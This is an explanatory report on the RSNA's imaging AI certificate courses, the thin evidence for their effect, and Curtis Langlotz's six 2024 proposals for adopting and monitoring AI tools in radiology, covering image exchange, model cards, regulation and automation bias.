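The society's most ambitious teaching program is the Imaging AI Certificate. The RSNA announced in July 2021 that it would open that autumn, but Murphy's *RSNA launches its first imaging AI certificate program* gives the opening date as 26 January 2022. The Foundational course had six modules of about three hours each, though RSNA's *Your residents need AI-focused radiology training* gives a lower average of 12 hours for a full course. Learners watch short videos, then annotate images, train a model and see how it performs. George Shih, one of the directors, said in 2021 that the course would focus more on how data and annotations affect a model, and how it then performs in a clinic, than on the algorithm itself.

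| Course | Opened | Directors | Langlotz's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | January 2022 | Matthew Morgan, Linda Moy, George Shih | Board liaison |
| Advanced | January 2023 | Imon Banerjee | Chair |
| Emergency imaging | January 2024 | Marta Heilbrun, Po-Hao Chen, Nina Kottler | President |

The RSNA credits Langlotz with leading the programme's development, but its announcements of the three courses do not mention him. The trade journalist Skoufalos writes that Morgan, Moy and Shih developed the curriculum. Morgan told him that the idea came from the RSNA's informatics committee, which Langlotz was then responsible for as a director. Most likely, Langlotz pushed for the programme from the board and other people designed and taught it.

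Banerjee, an AI scientist at the Mayo Clinic, directed the Advanced course with Heilbrun as adviser. It covers fairness across patient groups, faults in datasets, and regulation (RSNA, 2023). Its teachers included Hari Trivedi of Emory University and Melissa Davis of Yale. The society has since added courses on chest imaging and neuroradiology.

A second version of the Foundational course started in July 2026, and Imaging Technology News promoted the on-demand programme that September in *AI Certificate Program Being Offered by RSNA* (2026). RSNA's *Foundational AI Certificate Program (2026)* (2026) lists the price as $575 for standard members, $425 for trainees and $725 for non-members. The course is listed without credit, which gives doctors one less reason to enrol.

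### Deciding whether to buy a detection tool

Of RSNA's courses, the *Emergency Certificate curriculum* is the most relevant to a radiologist deciding whether to buy an AI product, such as software that flags bleeding in the brain on emergency CT scans. It teaches radiologists to judge a product on clinical, technical and business grounds, and shows them where to find which tools the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

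Even when a tool has been cleared, the radiologist needs to know which patients the company tested it on and whether they resemble the hospital's own. Langlotz told Medical Brief that without this information, everyone wonders whether a product will work for them. Morgan wants learners to ask vendors which groups of people are missing from the data and what the company did about it.

The radiologist then has to work out what the brochure's accuracy figures mean in daily practice. Suppose a tool catches 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one. If 40 in every 1,000 scans show a bleed, the tool catches 38 of them and raises 48 false alarms among the other 960, so fewer than half of its 86 alerts are right. At a hospital with only 20 bleeds per 1,000 scans, the same tool gives 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so just 28% are right. Radiologists there will trust it less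 and get less from it.

The curriculum then covers return on investment and the standards that let imaging systems exchange data. An alert saves no time if it opens in a separate window or does not reach anyone who can treat the patient. Moy cites CAD as a warning, because insurers' payments helped it spread before anyone knew whether it worked. She told Skoufalos that radiologists would not be "that naive again".

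Before signing a contract, the hospital should run the tool on its own past scans and compare the alerts with its doctors' diagnoses. Moy describes the certificate's aim as seeing whether models "really work for our own practices". The Emergency course includes three no-code experiments in training a model and teaches learners to assess whether cleared products suit their practice. But its published outline does not list a trial on the learner's own scans, which is the part of the job that a hospital will find hardest. The last module covers the period after purchase, when the tool's accuracy may drift and its users may come to rely on it too much.

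### What the teaching has achieved

Enrolment is the easiest measure to count but the least informative. Nearly 700 people had enrolled across the programme by July 2023, according to RSNA, equal to a little over 1% of the society's 2016 membership. RSNA does not appear to have published a later total.

The only measured results for the certificate come from *The Impact of an Artificial Intelligence Certificate Program on Radiology Resident Education* (Finkelstein, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024), in which 42 residents took the Foundational course over four months. The average test score rose from 37% to 73%, and residents who already knew something about AI gained about as much as the others. Even so, only 31 of the 42 agreed that the course had made them more familiar with AI in radiology.

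The improvement is large, but the study is weak evidence of lasting skill. All 42 residents took the course, so the study had no comparison group. They also answered the same questions before and after, as co-author David Mendelson told the RSNA, which makes a higher second score easier to get. The researchers called for research on how long the knowledge lasts and whether it carries over into practice, according to AuntMinnie's *AI certificate program increases knowledge among radiology residents*. The RSNA nevertheless tells residency directors that its training is "proven" to increase knowledge and skills.

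Studies of similar courses mostly rely on participants' own ratings. In *AI for Doctors*, participants in an online course rated their skills higher afterwards. *A framework to integrate artificial intelligence training into radiology residency programs* describes a three-day course for 12 people, whose average confidence rose from 3.25 to 6.5. They gave both ratings after the course, so they may have underrated their earlier confidence. Only two of the 12 found the sessions on building an algorithm useful, and participants wanted to hear more from radiologists who had chosen AI software. The course was small, but this feedback should worry the RSNA, which advertises hands-on model building as a strength of the certificate. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* describes a course for nine US residency programmes that took a different approach by having participants use an FDA-cleared product.

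No published study seems to have followed certificate holders back to work to see whether they reject bad products or catch more of an AI tool's mistakes. The RSNA offers testimonials, including one from a doctor who says the courses taught him to evaluate vendors and spot errors. Online teaching may not be enough for this, because a general course cannot teach the weaknesses of each particular tool. Kottler told Smithsonian magazine that radiologists need to know these weaknesses, for example that a tool fails on 30% of scans when the patient has moved.

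In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) warns that trainees who rely on AI from the start may never develop the judgement to overrule it. Wu suggests having them read each scan on their own before they see the AI's answer, and calls for research on whether such changes to training work. A department could test the certificate by giving radiologists with and without it the same scans, with some wrong AI answers mixed in. Showing that the certificate helps patients would take a much larger study, probably one that compared whole hospitals, and nobody appears to have run one.

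## Bringing AI into clinics safely: the six proposals of 2024

Langlotz gave his president's address in Chicago on 1 December 2024, the day his term ended. In it he discussed how hospitals should choose AI tools and keep them safe once in use, a subject his 2018 programme had left out.

He built the talk around a patient called Lane, Radiology Business reported. Lane was a 55-year-old former smoker with chronic kidney failure who fell off her bicycle in 2015 and went to hospital with chest pain. The radiologist saw no injury on her CT scan, but the contrast dye harmed her kidneys and kept her in hospital overnight. Detection software flagged four possible lung nodules, and the radiologist checked all four and decided one needed a follow-up. Five days later, X-rays showed broken ribs. In retrospect, these were visible on the original CT, according to AuntMinnie's *RSNA President* (2024).

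Six months later, an imaging centre near Lane's home scanned the nodule again. The centre did not have the earlier images, and Lane was told she needed a biopsy. She went back to the first hospital, paid $10 for a CD and took it to the centre. The nodule had not changed, so the biopsy was cancelled.

Langlotz then retold the story with better technology. In this version, software warns the doctors about Lane's kidneys, finds the broken ribs, raises no false alarms about nodules and puts its findings into a report for the radiologist to review. A chatbot explains the report to her at home, and the second clinic's archive retrieves the old scan automatically. Retrieving that scan, which does not require AI, would have spared her the biopsy scare.

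### Exchanging images without discs

Langlotz's first proposal was that hospitals send scans to each other over the internet, as many already do with other medical records. He wanted radiologists to press vendors of image-exchange software to make this universal. His slogan, "ditch the disk", came from a campaign that the American College of Radiology began in 2019 and the RSNA joined, according to the college.

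Pressure from customers may not be enough, because customers find it harder to leave a company whose system makes images hard to move. The American Hospital Association blames the difficulty of moving images on proprietary systems, inconsistent formats and a lack of exchange frameworks.

The US government has twice backed away from using its certification rules for electronic health records to fix this. It dropped an earlier requirement on images in 2015. In 2024 the federal health IT office (ONC) proposed that certified systems include links to images by January 2028, as ACR (2024) reported. It has since withdrawn that plan, according to AHIMA, an association of health-records professionals. The office returned to the issue in January 2026 with ASTP/ONC's *Request for Information* (2026), which sought public comment on whether to adopt standards for exchanging images. The responses may inform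 later rules but are not binding.

Voluntary efforts have moved faster. In July 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, launched a "Ditch the Disk" workgroup. Organisations that sign its pledge, set out in CMS's *Additional Use Case*, promise to answer valid requests with full-quality images, reports and complete metadata. The RSNA and Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, are among the early adopters. Officials did not say what outcomes the group should produce, according to *HHS expands health tech initiative* in Becker's Hospital Review.

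Epic released a working product that August. Doctors at health systems that use Epic can now fetch full-resolution scans from one another with one click (Pennic, 2026, *Epic Launches One-Click Care Everywhere Diagnostic Image Exchange*). Previously, they saw only the written report and a lower-quality copy. This would help Lane if both her hospital and the imaging centre were on Epic's network. Epic wants the federally sponsored exchange network to adopt the same open standards, which would let other systems join.

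### Letting patients donate their scans

The second proposal addressed the shortage of training data. Langlotz said that non-medical training sets were more than 100 times the size of medical ones, and that the data from a single institution could close much of the gap. He wanted patients to be able to opt in to donating their de-identified data, much as they register as organ donors. Antonopoulos, reporting for the RSNA, adds that Langlotz meant them to donate it after their care was complete. Hospitals would have to build the sign-up system, de-identify the data and protect it from attack. Langlotz also wanted a diverse team to guide what data the hospitals collected, so that the resulting models would work for everyone.

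The comparison with organ donation is imperfect. A scan can be copied without limit and resold as part of a product, and a patient who changes their mind cannot easily have it removed from a trained model. De-identification can also fail, as the volunteers who run the RSNA's challenges warn.

Opting in may also work against Langlotz's aim of fairness. If people who distrust hospitals are less likely to sign up, the training data will underrepresent them. Including everyone who does not object would give a fuller sample but weaker consent.

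No national donation scheme of this kind seems to have opened by late 2026. MIDRC, the shared image collection that Langlotz helps lead, has continued to grow, but its images come from hospitals and research groups rather than from individual patients who sign up.

### Whether radiologists and AI do better together

Langlotz's third proposal dealt with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. He called for more research on how people work with machines. He also said that a model's output should normally include an explanation of the reasoning and a confidence level, a recommendation that had already appeared in part in the 2019 research roadmap.

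Antonopoulos paraphrases Langlotz as saying that human and machine together are better than either alone. RSNA's *The Future of Radiology* quotes almost the same words from another speaker, the radiologist Nina Kottler. AuntMinnie quotes a more cautious statement from Langlotz, that the partnership "can enhance diagnostic accuracy and reduce workload". The stronger claim is still worth testing because so many plans for AI in hospitals depend on it. A full test has to measure the radiologist alone, the machine alone and the two together.

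The best evidence in its favour is the Swedish mammography trial by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show that the combination outperforms AI alone. The software also sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Some of the gain may have come from focusing second readings on those cases rather than from the software's advice.

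Other experiments have gone less well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, when both were often based on the same features of the image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

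Too much trust in AI is at least as harmful. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced readers were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Whether a radiologist and an AI tool do better together than either does alone depends on the tool, the radiologist and how the work is divided. Showing the model's confidence could reduce errors by helping radiologists judge when to trust the tool and when to be wary of it. The main objection is that a model can be confident and wrong, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Showing confidence needs testing with radiologists before it becomes the norm.

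AI tools can take up radiologists' time as well as reduce accuracy. In his January 2024 column, Langlotz expected tools that find subtle abnormalities to free radiologists for more rewarding work. By July 2026, he thought detection tools could also slow radiologists down, as he told Imaging Technology News. Lane's radiologist had to check four alerts to find one nodule worth following.

The report-drafting software Langlotz now prefers could save more time. Rad AI's co-founder, Jeff Chang, says reporting used to take 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. But drafts carry their own risk of automation bias, because it is easier to correct a wrong sentence than to notice a missing one.

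### Regulating AI after clearance

The FDA checks most AI tools for radiology before they go on sale. Langlotz's fourth complaint was that the system puts too much weight on this check and too little on what happens afterwards. He compared it to running a 2024 road race "on the chassis of a 1976 Oldsmobile Cutlass", a reference to the year Congress passed the law that still governs medical devices. Radiologists have the most at stake, since about three-quarters of the AI devices the FDA has authorised are for their field.

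Langlotz blamed the old framework rather than the regulators, who he said were doing a good job under difficult constraints. Fixing the framework would therefore require action from Congress as well as the FDA.

The FDA was already moving toward what Langlotz proposed. On 6 January 2025, five weeks after his address, it published draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI device, from design to use in hospitals, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The draft ran to 67 pages, so the agency must have been working on it well before Langlotz spoke. The FDA has been slow to finalize the guidance, and has placed the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, which is for lower priorities.

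The FDA did finish narrower guidance in August 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A company can describe in advance how it plans to change its AI product and what performance the new version must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time. The guidance makes it easier to update a model that has started to fail, but it is non-binding and does not require hospitals to check for failures.

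The objection to shifting attention to what happens after clearance is that errors can then reach patients before the regulator finds them. Relaxing the review before clearance in exchange for monitoring that nobody enforces would be a mistake. Langlotz did not propose that, and in his sixth proposal he called for clinical trials of high-stakes tools.

### Model cards and the test of ATLAS

In his fifth proposal, Langlotz wanted developers to publish model cards, which he compared to nutrition labels, so that radiologists could tell whether a tool suited their patients. His example of a mismatch was a model trained on adults and used on children. The proposal also included a "Consumer Reports for AI", named after the American magazine that tests products, which would publish unbiased comparisons and make vendors compete on accuracy.

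The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, had already finished a draft template for model cards in October of that year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* (2024). The vendor Aidoc filled in a sample card for its brain-bleed detector, using documents it had sent to the FDA.

From January 2025, a federal rule required makers of certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offered, including its training data, limits and measured performance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule that drops this requirement and the risk-management duties that went with it, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Most of the new rule takes effect in late December.

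When the government proposed the change, it said that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to the law firm Reed Smith. This challenge is fair, because a card helps nobody if doctors don't read it, but it is also a reason to study whether better cards lead to better purchases. The old requirement applied to tools such as sepsis alerts inside health records, so it probably missed most of the imaging software that radiology departments buy separately. Cards for those products were already voluntary and remain so.

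The RSNA's own answer is ATLAS, the Annotated Library of AI Systems, a free website it launched in November 2025. By March 2026 it held more than 230 cards describing models and datasets in 31 subspecialties, according to a release from the society (RSNA, 2026). The release quotes the journal editor Charles Kahn, who sits on the committees involved, but does not mention Langlotz.

A developer fills in a standard form, and the site checks the card's structure and links. Expert radiologists then review the card, and each published card gets a permanent identifier so that others can cite it, according to RSNA. None of these steps involves running the model on patients' scans, so a card can pass every check and still describe a tool that would do badly at the reader's hospital.

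The RSNA has not published a breakdown of who wrote the cards, so the share from developers could be large or close to zero. In *Automated extraction of artificial intelligence model and dataset characteristics from papers*, Suri, Gonzales and colleagues, including Kahn, used the language model GPT-5 to produce 283 model cards and 282 dataset cards from 311 papers. They write that all 565 cards are on ATLAS, but that is more than twice the RSNA's March figure. Perhaps many were added later, or the RSNA counts them differently.

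Extraction is cheap, at about 21 cents a paper, and fairly accurate. On a ten-paper test, GPT-5 earned 4,528 of a possible 4,620 points from expert graders. But Suri and colleagues found that the papers rarely report how well the patients represent the wider population or how the images were labelled. These are among the details a hospital most needs, and a language model cannot extract them if the paper leaves them out.

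ATLAS also covers only a small part of the field so far. In *OpenRad*, Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues (2026) built a rival catalogue of 1,694 radiology models for which the code or the model itself is openly available, and found ATLAS cards for only 27 of them. They say that few researchers follow the RSNA's reporting format, but they used it for all their own entries, so the format may become more influential than ATLAS itself.

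ATLAS fulfills part of the first half of the fifth proposal and none of the second. Users can compare what the cards report, but figures from developers who tested on different patients may not be comparable. A real Consumer Reports would run competing products on the same scans, with the answers hidden from vendors, and publish the results. MIDRC's withheld images could be used for this. But vendors would have to agree to take part, someone would have to pay, and a ranking on one set of patients might not hold at another hospital. No public comparison of this kind seems to exist for radiology products as a whole.

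### Trials and monitoring

The last proposal was for clinical trials before hospitals rely on AI in high-stakes settings, followed by monitoring for as long as they use it. The Swedish trial shows that a large trial is possible. The usual objection is that software changes faster than trials finish, so the version that passed may no longer be on sale when the results come out. Hospitals therefore still need to monitor AI after a successful trial. Langlotz proposed that AI and quality-improvement experts at each site track harms and check whether accuracy holds up as conditions change, such as when there are new scanners, a new clinic with different patients or a new strain of viral pneumonia.

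A change of patients can spoil a tool that still works exactly as it did before. Take an invented tool with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of patients who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it correctly clears 90% of those who don't). A hospital first uses it on emergency patients, 10% of whom have the disease, and then extends it to a screening clinic where only 1% do. For every 1,000 patients:

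| | Emergency department | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 50% | 8% |

Half of the alerts in the emergency department are real, but radiologists in the clinic have to check about 12 alerts to find one patient with the disease, and they may start to dismiss all alerts. A manager who only counted alerts would see the number fall from 180 to 108 and might think things had improved.

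Missed cases are harder to monitor. The clinic has ten sick patients per 1,000, so one extra miss lowers the measured sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A small hospital could take years to tell whether the tool was failing or the extra misses were due to chance.

In November 2024, shortly before the address, the American College of Radiology announced Assess-AI, a registry that pools AI results and compares each site's with those of other sites using the same or similar products, according to Healthcare IT News' *American College of Radiology launches AI quality registry*. Departments submit their data through the college's software and can see where their results differ from the rest, according to Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*. Assess-AI comes closer than ATLAS to providing the evidence Langlotz wanted because it uses results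 from real patients.

The RSNA had also taken a position on monitoring before he spoke. In January 2024 it joined radiology societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand in a statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by Brady, Allen and colleagues. The statement covers what buyers should consider before they install a tool and how to check that it stays stable and safe. Langlotz was president at the time but is not one of the 11 authors, so the statement counts only loosely as work he oversaw.

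Monitoring can also make an AI tool look more accurate than it is, and neither a statement nor a registry prevents this. Assess-AI collects radiologists' reports along with the AI's output, and hospitals will often use those reports to judge whether the AI was right. But a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may have gone along with it, so the two will agree even if the AI was wrong. To catch this, hospitals need evidence that the AI did not influence, such as biopsy results, later scans or a sample of cases that radiologists read without it. These checks all take time, which many departments hoped to save by using AI.
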